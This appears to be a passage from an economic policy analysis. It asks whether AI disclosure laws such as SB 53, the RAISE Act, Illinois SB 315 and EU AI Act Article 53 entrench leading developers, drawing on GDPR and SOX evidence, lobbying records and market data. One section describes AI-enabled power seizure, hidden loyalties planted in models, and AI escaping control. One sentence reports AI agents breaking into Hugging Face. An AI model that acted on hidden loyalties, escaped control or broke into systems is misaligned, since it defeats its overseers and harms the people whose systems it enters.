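Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, left out multinational companies so that they would have a comparison group unaffected by the GDPR. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they otherwise would have.

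Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to cut back this much. They found an increase of 22% on average, 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. This is good evidence that a rule can cost small firms proportionally more, even when the cost grows with the amount of data they hold.

The effect on total costs was tiny, however. Data and computing together became 5.3% more expensive for software firms, but they make up only about 12% of these firms' spending, so total costs rose by about 0.6%. The increase was 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. If the effect varied with firm size within software as it did overall, costs rose by about 0.8% for the smallest software firms and 0.4% for the largest, a difference that would rarely decide which firm survives.

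These figures leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which worry critics of AI rules most. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large organisations. At those costs, a hypothetical smaller business with revenue of $50 million would spend 3.4% of it on compliance, while a hypothetical large one with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.7%. The disadvantage for small firms was therefore probably larger than the estimates based on cloud records.

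Profits reflect fixed costs, but the results for profits are less clear. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined more than 276,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. They compared companies in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with companies in industries that sell little to them. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms more exposed to the EU, while sales did not change. The effect was no longer detectable from 2019, and much of the extra spending was one-off, so companies seem to have paid mainly to adapt.

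To compare large and small firms, Frey and Presidente added EU companies and measured size in three ways. When they used sales, they found no difference in the estimated fall in profits. When they used the number of employees, the fall was about two percentage points larger for small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms had a statistically significant fall. They conclude that small firms suffered more, but warn that their data contain too few small firms to study this well. They also do not claim that the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

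An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported much larger effects, with profits falling by 8% across all exposed firms and by nearly twice that at small technology companies. In the published version, the average effect across all industries is close to zero and not statistically significant. Predictions about AI rules that use the 8% figure therefore rely on a superseded result.

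Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* compares European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. Profit margins at European firms that use a lot of data rose 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and medium-sized firms did worst. The data end in the year the law took effect, when one-off costs were highest.

Johnson (2023) reviews this research in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concludes that most studies found harm to firms. He also warns that few have a suitable comparison group and that compliance and enforcement varied. The evidence is fairly consistent that small firms suffered more in the first year, but there is much less evidence that the disadvantage lasted or that paperwork alone caused it.

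### Disclosure rules that begin at a threshold

American securities law is a closer match for the state AI laws because it also exempts companies below a certain size. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act required listed companies to report on their internal controls, the procedures they use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts, and to have an outside auditor check those controls. Companies could delay complying if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

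In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev used this threshold as a natural experiment. A company with a float of $80 million is much like one with $70 million, so later differences between them probably come from the rule. The companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but they also paid more for their audits. On balance, the rule reduced the market value of small companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from the outside audit.

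The audit in Illinois's AI law resembles this one, because both check whether a company's procedures work as the company says they do. But the companies just above $75 million in float were far smaller than a developer with $500 million in revenue. An audit that cost $1 million a year would equal 1.3% of a $75 million float, but only 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. Iliev's result is therefore a reason to keep small developers exempt, which all three state laws do. It is weak evidence about whether the audit would hurt the companies that must pay for it. It also concerns companies' value to their shareholders, which a rule can reduce without helping any competitor.

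Thresholds create a different problem if companies stay small to avoid crossing them. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied several American disclosure and governance rules that apply only to companies whose public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, exceeds a set amount. They found unusually many companies just below the thresholds. They used the value that companies gave up to stay there to estimate that these rules together cost a typical listed company about 4% of its market value.

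The costs discouraged private companies from listing their shares more than they led listed companies to delist, which fits the worry that compliance costs deter newcomers most. But the costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies. The 4% also covers many rules, so it shouldn't be applied to a single reporting duty.

Companies near these thresholds could also avoid the rules and still grow if they stayed private or kept more shares in the hands of insiders. AI developers lack these options because the state AI laws cover private and listed companies alike, and a developer can stay below $500 million in revenue only by selling less or selling later. This should lead fewer developers to avoid the threshold, but those that do would give up growth.

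This kind of avoidance can be costly, as it was in France, where many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. These include duties to set up a works council and to prepare a plan before large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many stopped growing just short of 50 employees. The paper estimated that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

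Neil Chilson compared this French rule with California's revenue threshold. The comparison is right that firms have an incentive to stay below the threshold, but it probably overstates how strong that incentive is. A 2.3% labour tax increases with each person a firm hires, so it can discourage growth well beyond the threshold. A safety framework costs roughly the same for a developer with $510 million in revenue as for one with $900 million, so it gives a developer that has decided to cross the threshold little reason to stop growing. French labour laws also restrict how a firm manages its staff, while a disclosure law mainly requires a firm to describe its work.

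### A case in which disclosure increased competition

Some disclosure rules have helped smaller competitors. European countries generally require companies to publish their accounts and require some of them to have an audit, but they let smaller firms do less. Matthias Breuer (2021), in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?*, used these exemptions to study how the rules affect whole industries. The same size threshold exempts most firms in an industry of small workshops but few in an industry of large factories, so Breuer could compare industries where the rules covered different shares of firms.

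Breuer found that where more firms had to publish their accounts, competition in product markets increased and ownership became more widely spread. Published accounts can show potential entrants which markets are profitable and help investors judge unfamiliar companies. Breuer did not find clear evidence that the economy became more efficient, so the benefits may have come partly at the expense of existing firms.

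The audit requirements had the opposite effect, deterring smaller firms from entering because they imposed a fixed cost that outweighed the benefits to firms. Publication and auditing should therefore count as separate burdens in AI rules. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, and only of companies far larger than the ones Breuer found were deterred by audits.

Publishing AI safety frameworks may help competition less than publishing financial accounts does. Possible entrants most want to know how much existing companies earn, which accounts show. A safety framework instead describes how a company tests and protects its models, which is useful mainly to a company that has already decided to enter. Confidential filings, such as the EU's Model Reports, help competition even less.

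The GDPR also created a market for new suppliers. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of vendors that help with privacy compliance more than doubled by the end of 2018. AI rules could create a similar market for evaluators and auditors. These companies would not compete with Google or OpenAI, but they could lower compliance costs for companies that do by developing a test once and selling it to many developers.

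### What carries over to AI developers

The GDPR had no minimum company size, so a two-person app company had to comply just as Google did. It affected more than 20 million firms, according to Jiménez Hernández's presentation of the cloud-computing study. The three American state laws reserve most of their duties for large developers, so the GDPR findings are of little use in predicting their effects. If these laws harm competition, the companies most likely to suffer are those that have just passed $500 million and are trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

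Article 53 of the EU AI Act is much closer to the GDPR, since it applies to general-purpose model providers of every size. Some small providers may well leave the EU market or never enter it. But a 47% fall like the one in new apps is very unlikely. Many apps cost only a few thousand euros to build and earned almost nothing, while even a cheap general-purpose model costs far more to build than to document. Companies that adapt another developer's model are more like app developers, but the Act usually doesn't impose a provider's duties on them.

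Like the GDPR, Article 53's copyright duty limits the data that developers can use. When copyright owners reserve their works, a large developer can pay for a licence, but a start-up may have to train its model without them. If licences for good data cost €20 million, that would hurt a start-up far more than preparing any document the Act requires. Researchers who found fewer small model providers in the EU would have to separate the effect of these data limits from the cost of reporting before blaming transparency rules.

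Customers' preference for suppliers they trust is harder to judge. Under the GDPR, a website could be fined over how its vendors handled personal data, so it had a reason to choose them carefully. The state AI laws do not make a customer liable if a developer fails to publish a framework or report an incident. A bank may still prefer a developer with extensive safety documentation, but the law puts less pressure on the bank than the GDPR put on websites.

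That could change in the EU when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. A company that sells a hiring tool built on someone else's model will then have to show that the tool meets those rules, relying partly on information from the model's developer. It may choose a large developer because it expects better documents and support. Article 53 could reduce this advantage by requiring small developers to supply the information too, but the effect will depend on how much customers trust documents from a company they do not know.

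The way the EU calculates fines could also reduce competition. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. They suspect this was because GDPR fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for little business. Fines under the AI Act also depend on worldwide revenue. A developer that earns €1 billion, but only €10 million of it in the EU, could face a fine of €30 million, three times its European revenue. It might decide not to offer its model there, which would leave European customers with fewer alternatives to the largest developers.

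The GDPR's effects were strongest in the months after regulators could enforce it. The Commission gained its powers over model providers only in August 2026, so data from the next year or two could show whether small providers are leaving the EU. The American thresholds will be harder to study because so few developers have revenue near $500 million. Ewens, Xiao and Xu could look for gaps among thousands of listed companies, but with so few developers, researchers couldn't tell whether a gap was due to avoidance or chance.

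## Which companies supported and opposed the rules

Lobbying provides another test of the two theories of capture, because each predicts which companies will support a rule. If demanding rules protect large firms, the leading developers should support them and their challengers should oppose them. If large firms gain from weak rules, the leading developers should also oppose demanding ones, at least until legislators remove the parts that would burden them most.

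### Six measures from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main public positions. A company missing from a row may still have lobbied privately or through a trade group.

| Measure | Supported it | Opposed it or asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, who runs xAI | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws, 2025 | Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, which opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
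| EU Code of Practice, July and August 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
| SB 53, California, August and September 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which asked for other ways to comply |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz, through a political group it funds |
| SB 315, Illinois, spring 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | NetChoice, a trade group |

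Most leading developers opposed SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills. OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and Google and Meta also sent objections. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer, lists two investors in start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, among the opponents. Incumbents and the backers of their challengers therefore opposed the same bill, which counts against the theory that strict rules serve incumbents. Supporters of that theory can reply that SB 1047 threatened developers with liability for catastrophes, and that an incumbent would prefer a rule whose costs were mostly fixed.

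SB 53 was that kind of rule, yet Anthropic was the only major developer to back it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Other companies complained, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer calls these alternatives looser. That is doubtful for the Code, which requires more testing than SB 53. However, reports under the Code go to regulators, so the public would have learned less. An agreement with a federal agency could have required very little.

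By December 2025 OpenAI was supporting a state disclosure law. IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul first signed it. She had already agreed to align it with California's law, so the companies would not have to follow a second set of definitions.

Illinois fits the theory of weak rules less well, because SB 315 included the audit that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI wanted to help create a national standard for the most capable models, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The law firm Akerman expects the law to cover perhaps a dozen companies, so both developers supported an audit that would apply to them but to hardly any start-ups. But SB 315 was milder than a House bill that Anthropic also supported, which added duties to protect children who use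 chatbots, according to Capitol News Illinois.

NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that compliance would hurt start-ups disproportionately. It asked them to reject SB 315 or at least remove the audit requirement, although that requirement applies only to large developers. In a June letter asking the governor for a veto, NetChoice argued that companies could not meet auditing standards that did not yet exist. This practical objection was reasonable, but large developers stood to benefit from it.

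Signing the EU's Code is weaker evidence of support, because the AI Act binds providers whether they sign or not. Mistral announced in July 2025 that it would sign, days after its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay much of the Act for two years. Support for pre-emption is also hard to interpret, because incumbents and start-ups both save money if they have fewer laws to follow. Google and OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a single federal framework.

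The cost of complying cannot explain all these positions. Meta and Anthropic could easily afford it, but Meta refused to sign the Code and Anthropic backed all three state laws.

### Political spending

Two super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, started in August 2025 to oppose stricter AI rules. Meta set up one for California. The other, Leading the Future, began with commitments of more than $100 million. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article from The Verge, lists Leading the Future's backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity AI, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group has bought advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

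The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the Act, says that Leading the Future is copying Fairshake, a super PAC that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, used to work for Fairshake. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, also paid for advertisements against the Act. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release from the bill's sponsor, says that large technology firms spent millions of dollars on lobbying, though a sponsor has some reason to make the opposition look powerful.

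In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June the company promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on model testing and job losses.

Meta's spending is consistent with the theory that large companies capture regulation by keeping the rules weak. Andreessen Horowitz's spending is consistent with either theory, because the firm invests in start-ups that might struggle with strict rules and in larger companies that would have to follow them. Brockman's spending is the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI supported the RAISE Act while a group that Brockman, its president, helps to fund was attacking the Act's co-sponsor. The money was Brockman's own, so it may reflect a disagreement inside the company rather than a hidden company policy.

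### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came on October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

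Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a federal standard. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement rejecting "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He agreed with Vice President Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses and minimise harmful ones. He also pointed out that SB 53 spared smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

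Sacks's accusation fit SB 53 poorly because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It was stronger as a prediction that disclosure laws would lead to more demanding ones. By August 2026, Anthropic was asking for mandatory testing and for government power to block releases, and the two sides were arguing about those proposals instead.

The dispute resumed on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had left the White House by then, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies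 and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He said they did this by exempting companies with low revenue or low training costs, or models that were not at the frontier. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing.

Sacks replied that a new agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He said models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China. Kahn thinks this argument goes too far, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even if large chains find the rules easier to follow. Kahn's comparison fits disclosure rules better than approval rules, because restaurants don't have to send each new dish to an inspector, while Anthropic's plan would require developers to have each sufficiently large model tested.

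Both sides had money at stake. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. If regulation raised that valuation by 1%, the company's owners would gain almost $10 billion. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology start-ups, which generally gain from lighter rules. Their allies had financial interests too. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in 2025, is a partner at Greylock, which had invested in the company. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's attack, runs a competitor.

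### The federal requests of 2026

Until 2026, the leading developers that supported regulation mostly asked for disclosure. Amodei said in June that Anthropic had chosen transparency while the risks were still unclear, so that legislators could later use what developers reported to write more precise laws. Amodei argued that those risks had now arrived and that frontier models needed an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft.

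Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the benchmark scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

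The proposal would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. It would therefore not affect most small companies until they built a model good enough to compete with Google's. They would then need approval from a body funded largely by their competitors. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, includes one technology strategist's warning that FINRA-style standards would reflect the interests of member companies, whose views tend to dominate working groups. Another executive was more hopeful and cited the body through which American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear operators have a strong reason to be strict with one another because an accident at one plant damages them all. AI developers may have a similar reason, but they compete for customers far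 more directly.

The requests went further in September. Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, and OpenAI called on September 21 for international technical standards under American leadership, according to Mills (2026), *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

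The exemption for agreements to slow down is broader than the one in a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July, which would let AI developers share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an effort to attach an exemption to defence legislation. An agreement to slow down could reduce competition far more than sharing warnings about attacks, which has little effect on it. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on research mainly to keep up with one another. If all four cut that by 10%, each saves $2 billion and none falls behind the others. Disclosure laws offer incumbents no comparable benefit. The agreement might still be justified if the danger is serious enough, and developers outside it would have a chance to catch up unless the government made them slow down too.

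Critics on the left and the right objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the antitrust request "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. A lawsuit in September alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had already illegally agreed to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

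The law professor Zephyr Teachout made the fullest case against the requests in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that the requested ban on state enforcement, federal agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law would all free AI companies from laws that already restrain dangerous businesses. In her view, the threat of lawsuits discourages investors from funding products that could cause great harm, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can enforce the law even when a federal agency has fallen under an industry's influence. She writes that "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". She also argues that companies can share safety information without permission to collude.

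Teachout treats the requests as one industry programme, although Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. The argument is still useful because it separates disclosure from the other things developers want. Teachout favours adding new safety laws to existing ones, and the state reporting laws fit that description. They leave antitrust law in place, and none requires a licence.

A company that dislikes disclosure rules could still support a bill that combines them with limits on its liability. OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have required developers to publish a safety plan and limited their liability for catastrophes (Fortune, 2026). If a developer had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage for which it would have to pay, immunity would be worth $10 million a year to it. That is more than twice the $4 million estimated earlier as the cost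 of a large developer's duties under the state laws.

On September 29, President Trump and leading developers signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the developers did not get a licensing agency. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Meta, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. This weakens NetChoice's June argument that companies have no auditors to hire.

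Anthropic kept seeking a law, and in October it circulated a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account of the bill and calls it a "bad joke". Such a high threshold would rarely stop Anthropic, but it would also rarely stop a new competitor, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to keep others out.

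### What a company's support can show

A company may back a rule because it believes in it, because the rule will hurt rivals more, or because it expects a harsher rule otherwise. Public support for a mild law is consistent with all three motives. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the motives are equally likely at first, and a company would support the law 90% of the time if it were sincere, 70% if it wanted to burden small rivals, and 80% if it feared a harsher law. After the company announces its support, the probabilities of the three motives are about 38%, 29% and 33%, so the announcement is almost no help in identifying the motive.

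Suppose the company also asks legislators to exempt small firms, and would do so 60%, 10% and 50% of the time under the same three motives. The probabilities of the motives then become 53%, 7% and 40%. The request makes a plan to burden small rivals unlikely, but it leaves considerable doubt about whether the company is sincere. The table lists observations that would help to tell the motives apart.

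| Observation | If the company is sincere | If it wants to burden rivals | If it fears a harsher law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies it wants the rule to cover | Any that could do serious harm | Rivals that would struggle to comply | As few as legislators will accept |
| What it does once the harsher bill fails | Keeps supporting the mild one | Keeps supporting the mild one | Loses interest |
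| How it reacts to a costly new duty | Accepts the duty if it improves safety | Accepts the duty if rivals suffer more | Objects, unless the alternative is worse |
| What it asks for in private | The same as in public | Wider coverage | Exemptions and delays |

Fear of a harsher law doesn't explain Anthropic's record well. The company kept asking for more regulation after California, New York and Illinois had passed their laws, and in Illinois it supported the stricter bill. It also supported size limits, so it probably wasn't trying to burden start-ups. But it might still want to burden other large developers, particularly those that publish less than it does. Its proposed spending test could also burden well-funded newcomers.

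OpenAI's record is more consistent with fear of a harsher law. In 2025 it asked California for other ways to comply, then supported New York's Act once Hochul had agreed to align it with California's. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit is some evidence against this, though the House bill would have required more. A change of position also doesn't prove insincerity, because a company can change its mind when its models become more dangerous.

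Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He says large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than asked for new ones, and cites Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew while avoiding trouble under antitrust law. The opposition to SB 1047 and the limited support for SB 53 both fit this pattern, which is a broader reason to doubt that large developers seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

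Ball gives one example for his generalisation, and there is evidence against it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg offered to work with Congress on regulating social media, and said a large company like Facebook had the resources to follow additional rules while a smaller one might struggle. A June 2026 column in Reason treats this as an admission that regulation would help Facebook. Zuckerberg clearly understood the advantage, but he may have offered to cooperate mainly because Congress seemed likely to act anyway.

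Ball was also writing in April 2025, before the leading developers asked for mandatory approval of new models and an exemption from antitrust law. Those requests would do much more to protect them from competition than anything in the state disclosure laws. The requests weaken Ball's remark as a prediction, but they are weak evidence that the same companies supported disclosure to keep competitors out.

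## Whether the rules add to the power of the few leading developers

Disclosure laws could leave Anthropic and OpenAI with more power or less, whatever the companies hoped to gain by supporting them. Some AI safety researchers think this matters beyond its effects on prices and innovation, because they regard control of advanced AI by a few companies as a danger in itself.

### Why control by a few companies worries safety researchers

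Seizing a country by force has always required help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and engineers can go to the press. Some safety researchers fear that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do these people's work, the few in charge of the systems could take power with little help. They might train the systems to obey one leader instead of the law. A developer might hide a loyalty to itself in a model that an army or a ministry later uses. A company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best hacking and planning abilities to itself. If fewer companies were developing the most advanced AI, fewer people would have to join such a plot, and outsiders would be less likely to have an AI system good enough to resist it.

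All of this is speculative. It also relates to the fear that AI systems will escape human control. People who seized power this way would have to trust their AI systems and have few other people to check them, so a system with its own aims would have an unusually good opportunity to escape control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss of human influence that no one has to plan. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth from AI to influence policy, and favourable policy would then make them richer. Having more companies might not help, and strong competition could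 even speed the process up, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster.

Market share is also different from unchecked power. A city's only water company may have every customer and still have to open its books to a regulator that sets its prices. The tobacco industry had several competing companies, yet Kulveit and colleagues cite its long campaign to influence policy and culture as an example of economic power used against the public. Reporting rules could therefore affect the power of the leading developers by changing how many serious rivals they have and how accountable they are to everyone else.

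### How concentrated the market is

The leading developers' models are close in quality. On Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the top four developers were within 22 points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The previous year's report put the spread at about 97 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time.

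The table lists those scores beside estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Arena score, March 2026 | Computing power used, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1.19 million |
| xAI | 1,495 | 0.62 million |
| Google | 1,494 | 1.58 million (Google DeepMind only) |
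| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1.74 million |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | Not covered |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | Not covered |
| Mistral | 1,416 | Not covered |
| Meta | 1,335 | 1.00 million |

Computing power did not determine the ranking. xAI scored slightly higher than OpenAI with about a third of the computing power, and Meta came last with the equivalent of a million chips. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI rates about one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on its capabilities index. Apparently, a company with enough money can recover quickly after falling behind. Arena scores are an imperfect measure because developers can tune their models to do well there, and the scores in the table are nine months old.

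Revenue is much more concentrated. In May 2026, 34 leading AI start-ups were earning close to $80 billion a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of it, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) reported that their share had grown by 4.5 percentage points in six months. The South Korean journalist Hwang notes that the data exclude listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. The data also mix developers with start-ups that build on other companies' models, so 89% is not a share of any single market. Still, the two leaders were increasing their lead over other start-ups in sales while the best models were becoming harder to tell apart.

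The cost of computing is probably the main reason so few companies compete at this level. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, and the $4 million estimated earlier for a large developer's duties under the state laws would be about 0.01% of that. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on computing than on everything else combined. Both companies, like Anthropic, spent two to three times what they earned, so a newcomer needs investors who will accept losses on that scale.

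Challengers can still rent computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. That could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the two companies may not be able to sustain that pace.

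OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the companies that developers rent from are also their competitors. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI. A company that controls the supply of computing power can decide which developers can grow, but none of the reporting rules covers a company merely for owning chips.

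### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that a few companies will control advanced AI, because a developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. In 2026 the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the leading models, close to the three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate, so they are keeping pace without catching up. But on Arena, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026.

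Open-weight models have also become more useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they think almost nobody used DeepSeek's more famous R1 for economically valuable work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says that the leading open-weight models used to come almost entirely from Meta, but by early 2026 they all came from China. Fortune (2026) reports that start-ups, universities and mid-sized companies around the world are adopting Chinese models.

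Some of these models take relatively little computing to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. The two models had nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index, although Grok 4 came out six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 is below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The developers that currently offer customers the cheapest alternative to the leaders may therefore have no duties under the state laws and only the lighter ones in the EU.

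Even if customers can switch to another model, that may not restrain a company that keeps its strongest model to itself. The four-month lag is the gap between released models, but most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on an unreleased one. Western armies and ministries may also refuse to use Chinese models for sensitive work, which would leave them with only a handful of suppliers even if other customers had many.

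### How much of the concentration the rules could explain

Suppose 100 companies want to build frontier models. The cost of computing stops 95 of them, and reporting rules stop one of the other five. The rules account for only about 1% of the 96 companies that stay out, but they remove a fifth of the challengers that could afford to enter. In this example, the rules explain little of why the market is concentrated, but they still matter to someone who wants more challengers.

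The loss of one challenger matters most if any of them could become a serious rival. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from 41% with five challengers to 34% with four. The drop might be smaller, because compliance costs deter the companies that expect the least profit. But it would not be much smaller if companies are as bad at predicting their own success as the app developers affected by the GDPR apparently were.

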